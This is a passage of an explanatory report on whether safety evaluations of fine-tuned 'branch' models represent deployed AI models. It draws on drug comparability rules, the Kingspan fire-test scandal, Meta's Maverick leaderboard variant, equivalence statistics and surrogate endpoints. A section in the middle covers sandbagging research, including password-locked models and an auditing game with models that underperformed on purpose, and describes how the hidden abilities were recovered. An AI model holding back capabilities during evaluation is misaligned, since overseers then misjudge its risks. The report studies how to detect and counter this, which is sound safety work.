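European regulators later accepted an even larger process, at 4,000 litres, for patients of any age. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in its *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015) that they relied on physical and chemical comparisons with the intermediate-scale drug. To win the same approval in the United States, Genzyme began a trial comparing the 160-litre and 4,000-litre drugs in babies up to a year old. It had enrolled four of a planned 24 babies, only one of them on the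 4,000-litre drug, when the FDA declared the two versions comparable on 1 August 2014. Genzyme then stopped the trial, and EMA concluded that its results could not show whether the versions were comparable.

The FDA may have been right both to refuse the product in 2008 and to accept it in 2014, because the refused version came from 2,000-litre tanks and the accepted one from 4,000-litre tanks at another plant. BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014) quotes the FDA's finding that Lumizyme and Myozyme were "chemically and biochemically comparable". A direct comparison in infants would have been the best evidence, but the disease is so rare that Genzyme recruited only four in two years.

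### Kingspan K15 and the fire test on an older board

Kingspan K15 is a combustible foam insulation board for the outside walls of buildings. Official guidance in England allowed combustible insulation on buildings over 18 metres tall only as part of a complete wall system that had met set criteria in a large fire test, BS 8414. A pass covered only that exact combination of materials. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) describes how Kingspan used such tests to sell K15 for more than a decade. It is part of the final report of the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London.

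Kingspan tested a system containing K15 in May 2005, and the system appeared to meet the criteria. The outer panels in the test were non-combustible boards that nobody would install on a real building. By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a different K15, with a new mixture of foaming chemicals and small perforations in the foil facing. The foil's manufacturer had warned in July 2005 that the perforations could let gases from the burning foam escape and catch fire.

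In 2007 and 2008, four tests of wall systems containing the new board all failed. The laboratory stopped the first one early because the building was in danger of catching fire, and a Kingspan project leader described it as a "raging inferno". Kingspan's managers pointed out that other parts of the wall might have caused the failures, which was a fair point because the tests covered whole systems and these walls differed from the one tested in 2005. But Kingspan also had indicative laboratory tests comparing the old and new boards directly, in which the new one ignited faster and had double the heat output.

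Kingspan kept using the 2005 result. In October 2008 the British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, issued a certificate that described the test. Kingspan's contract with the board required it to disclose changes to the product, but the board did not know that Kingspan had stopped making the tested version or that four later tests had failed. In May 2009 LABC, which represents local authority building inspectors, issued a certificate based mainly on the board's. The surveyor who drafted it had no expertise in fire testing and had not read the test reports. He wrongly wrote that K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. Ten days after the certificate's date, a Kingspan manager told colleagues to do no more large-scale testing.

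Wintech, a firm of façade engineers, had questioned the evidence for K15 since 2006, and by 2014 the building inspection company NHBC was threatening to stop accepting it on tall buildings. In July 2014 Kingspan passed another test, using a trial board it never sold, which had a different foaming chemical and thicker foil perforated on only one side. The laboratory called this board simply K15 in its reports, and Kingspan used the result to sell the standard version. Kingspan did not withdraw the 2005 and 2014 results until October 2020. Moore-Bick and colleagues call this conduct "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty".

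K15 played a limited part in the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in June 2017. It made up about 5% of the tower's insulation, and Kingspan did not know until afterwards that it was there. Most of the insulation was a competing product, Celotex RS5000. The inquiry found that the flames spread so quickly mainly because of the aluminium cladding panels, which had polyethylene cores. It did find an indirect connection to Kingspan, whose false claims about K15 drew Celotex into the market for tall buildings, where Celotex used dishonest methods of its own. Kingspan emphasises that it had no role in the refurbishment or the cladding design. Shares Magazine's *Kingspan claims vindication with latest Grenfell Inquiry report* quotes the company acknowledging "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in its UK insulation business.

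Kingspan had already burned the old and new boards side by side, a comparison that would have exposed the substitution, but certifiers and customers hadn't seen the results. They could have asked for the date and exact formulation behind each test and compared those details with a board from an ordinary delivery. Readers of a system card are in a similar position when a developer reports scores without identifying the snapshot it tested or the training that followed, because the developer may know about an important difference that outsiders have no way to discover.

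### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

When Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that rates models by having people vote between two anonymous models' answers to the same question. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site.

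Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version people could download came 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard. A fall of 30 places can exaggerate the difference in quality, since many models may have similar ratings, but anyone who chose Maverick because of its earlier rank would have got a different model from the one that ranked second.

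Within days, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. It released more than 2,000 head-to-head results and changed its rules. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tries "all types of custom variants", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but readers could learn very little from that label about how it differed from the release.

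Part of the experimental model's advantage came from presentation. LMArena can adjust its ratings for features such as answer length and formatting, and this adjustment dropped the model from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle*. It still ranked far above the released model, which was 32nd. The remaining gap could reflect better answers, or something else that voters liked and the adjustment didn't cover, such as a friendlier tone.

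Ranking both versions before the announcement would have taken little effort and revealed the problem. LMArena could do it within a week because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had kept the weights on its own servers, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta for access to the right version.

The experimental model was a poor guide to what Maverick's users would get. However, a variant trained to win people over could still help a developer estimate how persuasive others might make the open-weight model.

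### The comparability rule for medicines

Manufacturers of biological drugs often change their processes, so regulators have a standard way of deciding how much of the old evidence still counts, an international guideline called ICH Q5E. It took effect in Europe in June 2005 and appears in EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005). It applies mainly to protein drugs, and only where one manufacturer makes both versions and can compare them directly. The two versions must be highly similar, but they can differ if the manufacturer knows enough to be confident that the differences won't make the drug less safe or effective.

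Under the guideline, the manufacturer starts by comparing the drug's quality attributes before and after a change. These are measurable features such as structure, purity and biological activity. The manufacturer should decide beforehand how similar the attributes need to be. Its next step depends on the result, and the guideline does not set a size of change above which a clinical trial becomes necessary.

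| Result of the comparison | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| The versions are highly similar and no harm is foreseeable | Treat them as comparable without animal or clinical studies |
| They look highly similar, but the tests might miss a difference that matters | Consider better analytical tests, animal studies or clinical studies |
| They look highly similar apart from some differences, and existing knowledge gives good reason to expect no harm | Treat them as comparable |
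| They look highly similar apart from some differences, and harm remains possible | Consider animal or clinical studies, since more analysis is unlikely to help |
| They are not highly similar | Treat them as not comparable |

EMA's *Guideline on comparability of biotechnology-derived medicinal products after a change* (2007) describes this process as starting with quality studies and adding animal and clinical evidence if necessary. The animal or clinical part is a bridging study in the guideline's strict sense, because its data let a manufacturer extend existing results to the changed drug.

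The evidence a change needs therefore depends heavily on how well the manufacturer understands it. A small chemical difference whose effects in patients are unknown may need a clinical trial, even though a larger, well-understood one may not. With alglucosidase alfa, the FDA evidently thought in 2008 that harm remained possible, while European regulators were satisfied with the physical and chemical evidence for the drug they later approved. Both approaches fit the guideline, which leaves much to judgement.

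The guideline might not have prevented the Eprex cases. If the company's chemists hadn't looked for compounds from the stopper, they could have found the two formulations highly similar and foreseen no harm. The guideline recommends stability studies and mentions that metal ions leaching from a container can affect a drug, but a manufacturer still has to choose tests that can detect the problem.

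Several of its other recommendations would suit AI evaluations. The routine tests a manufacturer runs before releasing each batch are generally not enough to judge a change in the manufacturing process, because they confirm ordinary quality and don't describe the product fully. The manufacturer should also check whether a series of small changes has added up to a large one. If it changes the process late in development and plans no further clinical trials, it should compare the versions as thoroughly as it would for a drug already on the market.

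A developer that tests a branch and then continues training the production model has made a late change of this kind. Ordinary benchmark scores might show that the two models are broadly similar, much as routine batch tests do for a drug. But developers can't yet reliably tell from a difference in weights how it affects a dangerous capability. By the guideline's reasoning, the developer would need to run at least some of the dangerous-capability tests on both models.

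## Testing whether a branch represents the production model

A developer can give the branch and the production model the same ordinary test and compare the results. But the production model will refuse most dangerous tasks, so for those the developer needs indirect evidence that the branch represents it. The developer can check how alike the two models are on tasks that both will attempt, how much the branch's score depends on chance variation in its training, and whether that training would have brought out an ability the model was hiding. Outsiders also need to know that users are getting the model the developer tested.

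### Comparing the models on tasks neither refuses

Suppose the branch and the production model each answer 60 out of 100 harmless laboratory questions correctly. With so few questions, one model could easily be five percentage points better than the other despite the equal scores. Checking for a statistically significant difference doesn't help much, because a small enough set of questions will almost never reveal one.

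An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the true difference between the models is smaller than a chosen margin, the largest difference it can tolerate. The developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and calls the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which applies the method to medical AI, explains that this amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Grosser (2023), in *A Deep Dive*, describes the same approach for comparing two drug products, and the FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) replaced 2001 guidance on it.

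The acceptable margin between the branch's score and the production model's depends on the decision. If serious danger begins at 80% and the branch scores 70%, a three-point difference wouldn't affect the decision, but if the branch scores 78%, the same difference could put the production model above 80%. As with the comparability rule for biological drugs, the developer should set the margin before testing, so that the results can't influence it.

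Suppose both models succeed on about 60% of tasks and the margin is 3 points. The developer wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models really are equally good. If each model gets its own random sample of tasks, each sample needs

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,600 tasks

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test. The 1.282 corresponds to a 10% chance of failing at each end of the margin, or 20% in total. The middle term reflects how much the scores vary by chance. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of tasks.

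Giving both models the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed to compare them. Only tasks that exactly one model solves contribute to the difference between them, and the share of such tasks replaces the middle term in the formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing for this reason and calls the gain "free".

The size of the gain depends on how often the models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with versions compressed to reduce running costs, and found a median disagreement rate of 12% across 1,707 comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that pairing roughly halves the variance for typical pairs of models. At a 60% success rate, that implies disagreement on about 24% of tasks. The table applies the formula to these rates.

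| Share of tasks on which only one model succeeds | Source of the rate | Paired tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Lower quartile of Singh's comparisons | 600 |
| 12% | Median of Singh's comparisons | 1,100 |
| 22.5% | Upper quartile of Singh's comparisons | 2,100 |
| 24% | Typical pair of models, from Wang | 2,300 |
| 48% | Two models whose successes are unrelated | 4,600 |

A branch fine-tuned on virology has probably changed more than a compressed model, so its developer should measure the disagreement in a small pilot rather than assume 12%. (Singh's tables give task counts about 28% lower for the same margin because the formula there allows each one-sided test a 20% chance of failing, which leaves only about a 60% chance of passing both.) At 12% disagreement, a true difference of one point between the models would also raise the number of tasks needed from 1,100 to about 1,850.

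Suppose the developer runs 1,200 tasks, and the branch alone solves 75 while the production model alone solves 69. The branch is 0.5 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from 1.1 points behind to 2.1 points ahead. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the models are equivalent on these tasks.

Existing tests of dangerous capabilities are far too short for this comparison. At 12% disagreement, the developer would need to accept a margin of about 10 points on ProtocolQA (108 questions) and about 14 points on TroubleshootingBench (52 questions) to have the same 80% chance of success. These margins are optimistic because the formula relies on an approximation that fails on very small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that on a test with 15 questions, the usual error bars can shrink to zero or extend past 100%.

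If the developer can't write more questions, it can ask each one several times. Wang found that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, and averaging removes much of it. In one example, two training runs began from the same checkpoint, much as a branch and a production model do. With one answer to each of 500 programming tasks, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

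A developer that claims only an upper bound just has to show that the production model isn't more than three points better than the branch. It doesn't matter if the branch is much better. This takes about 800 paired tasks if the two models' results differ on 12% of them.

The branch and the production model need to be tested with the same prompts, tools and marking rules. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's output, and the model's accuracy on a maths test rose from 23% to 57%. A branch's score could change for a similar reason if fine-tuning teaches it to format its answers differently.

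Equal averages can also hide differences between subjects. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A developer worried about virology should therefore run a separate equivalence test on harmless laboratory work, since a large test of general knowledge could hide a difference in that area. The developer should also publish the result for each question so that others can check. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance or the matching question-by-question results.

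### Training more than one branch

An equivalence test evaluates one particular branch. If the developer trained that branch again on the same data but with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, it would get a slightly different model. Adding more test questions doesn't reduce this variation, and the developer can measure it only by training more branches with different seeds.

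In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied 150 fine-tuned checkpoints of two small open models. They trained the models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, repeated each recipe with five seeds, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the data four times might fulfill 73% or 82% of them, depending on the seed. Part of that spread may come from randomness in the answers, since results also varied when they retested a single checkpoint.

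These scores measure willingness to help with unsafe requests, not capability, and the models are much smaller than commercial ones. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much a virology branch's score would vary. But nine points is three times the margin in the worked example, so a developer shouldn't assume the variation is negligible.

The training data mattered as well. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers, it was much less likely to fulfil unsafe requests than when they trained it on the original answers to the same questions. A developer that changes only the seed would miss effects like this, so it should also try different data and stop training at several points.

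Varying the training too freely can produce some bad branches. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five datasets. Some datasets consisted of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and models trained on them sometimes gave one-letter answers to open-ended safety questions. The automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For one version of Qwen-4B trained on multiple-choice science questions, it rated 49% of answers harmful, compared with 27% before training.

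The choice of test could reverse a conclusion. After training on school maths problems, a Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model performs the task it is meant to learn. For a virology branch, that would mean choosing the settings that do best on virology questions not used in training, reading a sample of the answers, and only then measuring the spread.

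Suppose five such branches score 66%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 74%. A developer predicting the level of risk might report the average, 70%. For an upper bound, it should use at least 74%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth branch would run from about 61% to 79%. The interval is wide because five branches are too few to estimate the variation precisely. Training dozens of branches on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss work would be expensive. A developer could reduce the cost by repeating only the last stage of training, but it would miss any variation from earlier stages.

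### Planting a hidden capability

All five branches could still score too low if the model holds back an ability and the training doesn't bring it out. To test for this, the developer needs a model whose real ability it already knows. Researchers make one by deliberately hiding an ability in a model, and then they try to recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. The difference between a model's scores with and without the password is the size of the hidden ability. Testers then try to recover it without knowing the password, and their success can be expressed as

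recovery rate = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 30% when locked, 70% with the password and 66% after elicitation, the recovery rate is 90%.

In these early experiments, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code. A multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

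The failures matter more for evaluation branches. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model improved but often stayed far below its real ability, no matter how many demonstrations it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusions from that test. Reinforcement learning needed no demonstrations, but it could fail if the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

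*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours in which they weren't allowed to train the models, the testers classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they got two right.

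The testers did much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them, and a developer that wants an upper bound on a model's abilities needs the recovery. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both underperforming models, although the researchers showed this for one of them only after the contest, because the testers had run out of time.

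The method can overshoot, however. One of the two models was hiding 13 points of ability on hacking tasks, but the training raised its score by about 35 points, a recovery rate of roughly 270%. An honest model also gained 10 points on a science test. These gains might reflect real ability that ordinary prompting had missed, or something the models learned from the demonstration. A developer would need to know which explanation is right to predict the level of risk.

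Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but it did not recover the hidden abilities, and performance on most tests got worse. Earlier studies had succeeded with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the test. Training on other tasks recovered the abilities of the model that underperformed broadly, but not those of the model that underperformed only on the hacking tasks. A helpful-only branch could therefore miss a narrowly hidden ability, as Redwood Research warned.

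Researchers have since tried to recover abilities without retraining. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted a small part of a model's internal activity to match its activity when performing honestly. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning does. The method needs a few examples of honest performance, which are easy to get when the password is known but might not be when a model is under real suspicion. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also recovers suppressed abilities, by switching off selected internal components.

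These recovery rates depend on how firmly the researchers hid the ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that kept withholding answers despite repeated prompting and training on unrelated material. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons, and that ten models are too few to estimate how often a method works.

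A developer could still learn a lot by hiding an ability behind a password in a copy of its own model and giving the copy to the team that builds the evaluation branches. The team should use exactly the recipe it uses for real branches, without knowing the password or which tasks it unlocks. If the team recovers only 60% of an ability hidden in a simple way, the developer has little reason to trust the recipe on a model that might be hiding something on its own. Recovering 95% would be encouraging, but only for abilities hidden in a similar way.

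### Checking that users get the tested model

The branch also has to be compared with the version of the production model that is actually in use. A company may update the model's weights after testing, or compress them to make the model cheaper to run. If the weights are open, anyone can check a downloaded file by computing its hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Users of a closed model can't see the file, so they have to rely on the company's records or study the model's answers.

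A model can give different answers even when its weights haven't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that the text can depend on the hardware, the software and even which other requests the computer is processing at the time, because small rounding errors accumulate. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much the tested model's own answers vary before judging whether the served model is different.

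Suppose an evaluator saves the tested model's results on 1,000 harmless questions. On a second run of the same model, 4% of the questions change from right to wrong or the reverse. If the served model's results differ from the saved ones on 12%, the company has probably changed the weights or the way it runs them. The evaluator could miss this by comparing only the total scores, since gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

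Kübler and colleagues developed a test for the narrower question of whether a modified model has become worse. They take only the questions on which the two versions disagree and check whether the original wins significantly more than half of them. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with compressed working memory scored 0.79 points below the original, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from noise if the evaluator treated the two scores as independent. With the paired test, the probability of chance producing a result at least this lopsided was about 0.00002. With enough questions, the test can detect a drop of 0.3 points.

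To check whether the branch and the production model are the same, an evaluator would have to look for gains in capability as well as losses, because gains are the bigger worry. It should also send its questions through an ordinary customer account, because a separate evaluator account could be given a version that customers don't get, much as the board Kingspan tested differed from the one it sold.

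Even a close match can't rule out rare differences, just as a small bridging study would probably have missed the Eprex cases. Version records can fill some of these gaps. For each published score, the developer could record the hash of the weights it tested, any training that followed, and the tools and settings it used, then keep the same record for the model it serves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators can interpret results more accurately if they know whether the company tested fine-tuned variants. It also argues that evaluators should keep access to the same model after the company replaces it, so they can repeat the tests. Outsiders have to trust the company's records unless one of them can inspect the weights and compute the hash.

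### Whether results on harmless tasks carry over to dangerous ones

Comparing the models on harmless tasks can miss differences in how they respond to dangerous requests. Refusal training acts specifically on those requests, and a sandbagging model would also have most reason to underperform on them. The branch and the production model could therefore give similar answers about keeping cells alive but very different answers about weapons. The developer can't solve this by adding more harmless tasks, because none of them would test how the models respond to dangerous requests.

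The developer can get closer by fine-tuning a copy of the final production model with the same recipe it used for the branch. Neither copy would then refuse, so the developer could run the equivalence test directly on the dangerous tasks. A large difference would show that something in the later training mattered. This takes time just before release, which developers often branch early to avoid, but the developer could at least do it for the most worrying subjects.

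However, the two copies might agree because both are still holding back. The response is to use Redwood Research's remedy for sandbagging, fine-tuning on tasks close enough to the dangerous ones that the model would hold back on them too. The experiments with hidden abilities support this fairly well. Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock one subject by training on another, but this did little when the training subject had never been locked. Le and colleagues recovered hazardous knowledge by fitting their adjustment on school science questions, where the model was also underperforming. The model that underperformed only on hacking tasks in the UK contest fits this pattern.

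Whether the model underperforms on the training tasks seems to be what matters, and a developer usually can't check that. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back on only one task, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test half, where training may never affect it. More tasks would help, but realistic dangerous tasks are hard to write.

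Training on tasks so close to the test also risks inflating the score, as with OpenAI's ProtocolQA exercises. In the UK contest, one demonstration of tic-tac-toe brought most models, including honest ones, to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by copying the demonstrated moves. If any model could learn the test from the training examples like this, the score would be poor evidence about the production model.

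The reply is weakest where models are better than people. Fine-tuning on demonstrations relies on someone being able to demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it. Claude Mythos 5.1 already scores more than twice the expert average on one virology test, so training it to imitate experts could lower its score. Even a model that isn't better overall may do best by working differently from people. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

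Training a model by rewarding good results doesn't require demonstrations, but someone has to be able to recognise a good result, and the model has to produce one occasionally. Both conditions are easy to meet for a multiple-choice question. For a new biological design, graders may not know whether it would work without building it, which could be too dangerous. If the branch scores low on such a task, the model might lack the ability, or the training might have failed to reveal it. The production model could get the same low score for either reason, so finding the branch and the production model equivalent wouldn't help the developer tell which it was.

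## Statistical criteria within a single trial

Even if a branch matches the production model perfectly, its score may not predict harm, because that also depends on the second link, from capability to harm. Biostatisticians have worked on the equivalent question for drugs since the 1980s. Their earliest methods use data from a single trial, in which researchers measure both the surrogate and the true endpoint in every patient.

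### Prentice's definition and criteria

Statisticians at first defined surrogates loosely, for example as any endpoint that researchers measure in place of the true one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. This definition does not address the size of the effect.

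Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint, and let f(Y | T) be the distribution of Y among patients who received treatment T. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out Prentice's approach as four criteria.

| Criterion | In words |
|---|---|
| f(Y \| T) ≠ f(Y) | The treatment affects the true endpoint |
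| f(S \| T) ≠ f(S) | The treatment affects the surrogate |
| f(Y \| S) ≠ f(Y) | The surrogate predicts the true endpoint |
| f(Y \| S, T) = f(Y \| S) | Among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no difference to the true endpoint |

Buyse and Molenberghs applied these criteria to a trial of interferon in 190 people with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon was harmful. At one year, 54% of the patients on interferon had lost three lines, compared with 38% on placebo, and the percentages who had lost two lines at six months were almost the same as these. Patients who had lost two lines at six months were far more likely to have lost three at one year. The trial therefore met the first three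 criteria.

To check the fourth, we have to compare patients who had the same result at six months.

| Result at six months | Lost three lines by one year, placebo | Lost three lines by one year, interferon |
|---|---|---|
| Lost fewer than two lines | 9 of 65 (14%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Lost two lines or more | 30 of 38 (79%) | 38 of 47 (81%) |

The fourth criterion requires the two percentages in each row to be equal. They differ a little, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.34). That doesn't prove the criterion holds, because a trial this small could easily miss a real difference. A developer who compares two models on 100 questions could easily miss one for the same reason.

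The fourth criterion is also demanding in substance, because it requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's full effect on the true endpoint. If tumour shrinkage is the surrogate for survival, the drug must not have fatal side effects, and it must not help patients whose tumours fail to shrink. Prentice describes a similar difficulty with using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate in screening trials. The definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women who meet it face the same risk whether or not they had screening.

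Meeting the criteria may not be enough either. Buyse and Molenberghs show that the four criteria match Prentice's definition when the surrogate has two values, but not always when it has more. In their artificial example, 20%, 50% and 80% of patients with low, middle and high surrogate values have the bad outcome. The treatment moves patients out of the middle group in both directions, so the surrogate changes, yet 56% of patients have the bad outcome with or without treatment. Prentice rules out such cases with an extra assumption that he considers usually harmless.

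Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his criteria. He cites a large trial in which the intervention reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but evidently did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. The Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025) calls the criteria too rigid for practical use because a surrogate rarely captures a treatment's whole effect.

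### Why correlation is not enough

The third criterion, that the surrogate predicts the outcome, is usually the easiest to establish, and people often mistakenly treat it as sufficient. Fleming and DeMets criticized this mistake in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (1996), writing, "A correlate does not a surrogate make". A measure can be good for predicting which patients are likely to do badly but useless for predicting how a treatment will affect them, which is what a surrogate has to do.

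One of Prentice's examples is smoking history as a surrogate for lung cancer. It might be a reasonable surrogate in a trial of an educational programme that prevents cancer by getting people to smoke less. It would be no use in a trial of a drug meant to prevent cancer in some other way, even though smoking predicts lung cancer equally well in both trials.

Whether a branch's score reflects harm depends on the intervention in the same way. If a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the branch's score may fall, and that fall may be evidence about harm. If the developer instead adds a classifier that blocks dangerous conversations, the branch's score doesn't change, however much harm the classifier prevents. The developer therefore can't validate the score once and use it for every kind of safety measure.

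### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, turned Prentice's fourth criterion into a matter of degree. They estimate the treatment's effect on the true endpoint twice, first without adjustment (β) and then after adjusting for the surrogate (β_S):

proportion explained = 1 − β_S ÷ β

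The proportion is 1 if the effect disappears once we adjust for the surrogate, and 0 if the adjustment makes no difference. Freedman and colleagues suggest accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Heart attacks or coronary deaths occurred in 6.9% of the men on the drug and 8.8% of those on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol at one year shrank the drug's effect, measured in log odds, from −0.261 to −0.131. Cholesterol therefore explained about half the effect, but the confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, too wide to be informative.

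The interval is wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, which trials usually measure imprecisely. In this trial the effect was only about twice its standard error, and Freedman and colleagues calculate that it should be at least four times. Even at four times, a surrogate that truly explained the whole effect would have about a 92% chance of being shown to explain more than half of it, but only about a 25% chance of being shown to explain more than three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who already have such strong evidence about the true endpoint hardly need a surrogate.

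More data would not fix the other defects. One is that the share of the effect the surrogate explains depends on the scale. Suppose a treatment multiplies the odds of disease by 7.4, or by 2.7 after adjusting for the surrogate. The surrogate then explains 50% of the effect in log odds but 73% of the increase in the odds, and there is often no good reason to prefer one scale to the other. Another defect is sensitivity to errors in measuring the surrogate. A man's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of what cholesterol contributes, and the rest looks like an effect that did not act through cholesterol. A branch's score on a 52-question test would have the same problem.

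Buyse and Molenberghs also show that the proportion mixes two separate quantities. When both endpoints are normally distributed and on a standard scale, it equals

correlation between S and Y within each treatment group ÷ (effect on Y ÷ effect on S)

A correlation of only 0.5 gives a proportion of 100% if the treatment affects the true endpoint half as much as the surrogate, while a perfect correlation gives 50% if the treatment affects the true endpoint twice as much. They therefore recommend reporting the correlation and the ratio of effects separately. In the eye trial, the correlation between average vision at six months and at one year was 0.75 (interval 0.69 to 0.82), but the interval for the ratio of effects ran from −0.48 to 3.39. The trial showed that the surrogate tracked patients' sight very well, but it provided almost no evidence about whether the surrogate tracked the treatment's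 effect.

### Direct and indirect effects

The proportion can also fall outside 0 to 1 even when we know every quantity exactly. A treatment's effect can have an indirect part, which works through the surrogate, and a direct part, which bypasses it. *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained by a Surrogate Marker* (Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut, 2005) connects Freedman's measure to causal effects of this kind. In a simple additive model, the proportion explained is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

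Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology papers from a model's training data. Because the model now seems safer, the developer also moves its users to an interface with lighter screening. Let S be the branch's score, let T be 1 if the developer takes this package of measures and 0 otherwise, and let H be the expected number of serious incidents a year. Suppose we somehow know that

H = 0.2S + 3T

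Before the change, the branch scores 60 and H is 0.2 × 60 = 12. Afterwards, the branch scores 50 and H is 0.2 × 50 + 3 = 13. The 10-point drop in score accounts for two fewer incidents a year and the lighter screening for three more, so the total effect is one more incident a year. Adjusting for the score leaves the direct effect of 3, so the proportion explained is 1 − 3/1 = −2.

A surrogate can't explain minus 200% of anything. The table keeps the indirect effect at −2 and varies the direct effect.

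| Direct effect | Total effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 |
| +2 | 0 | Undefined |
| +3 | +1 | −2 |

The measure behaves like a proportion only when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. It fails when the signs differ, which is when the developer most needs a warning. The two effects, −2 and +3, are still clear, and a developer who knew them would restore the stricter screening and keep the papers out of the training data.

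### Principal surrogacy

All of these methods adjust for something that happens after treatment begins, which can mislead even in a randomised trial. Take two men whose cholesterol is 220 after a year, one on the drug and one on placebo. The man on the drug might have been at 260 without it. He may differ from the other man in diet, genes or the state of his arteries, so if he has a heart attack, we can't tell whether the drug or one of those differences was responsible. Randomisation made the two groups alike at the start, but the men in each group who later reached 220 may still differ in these ways.

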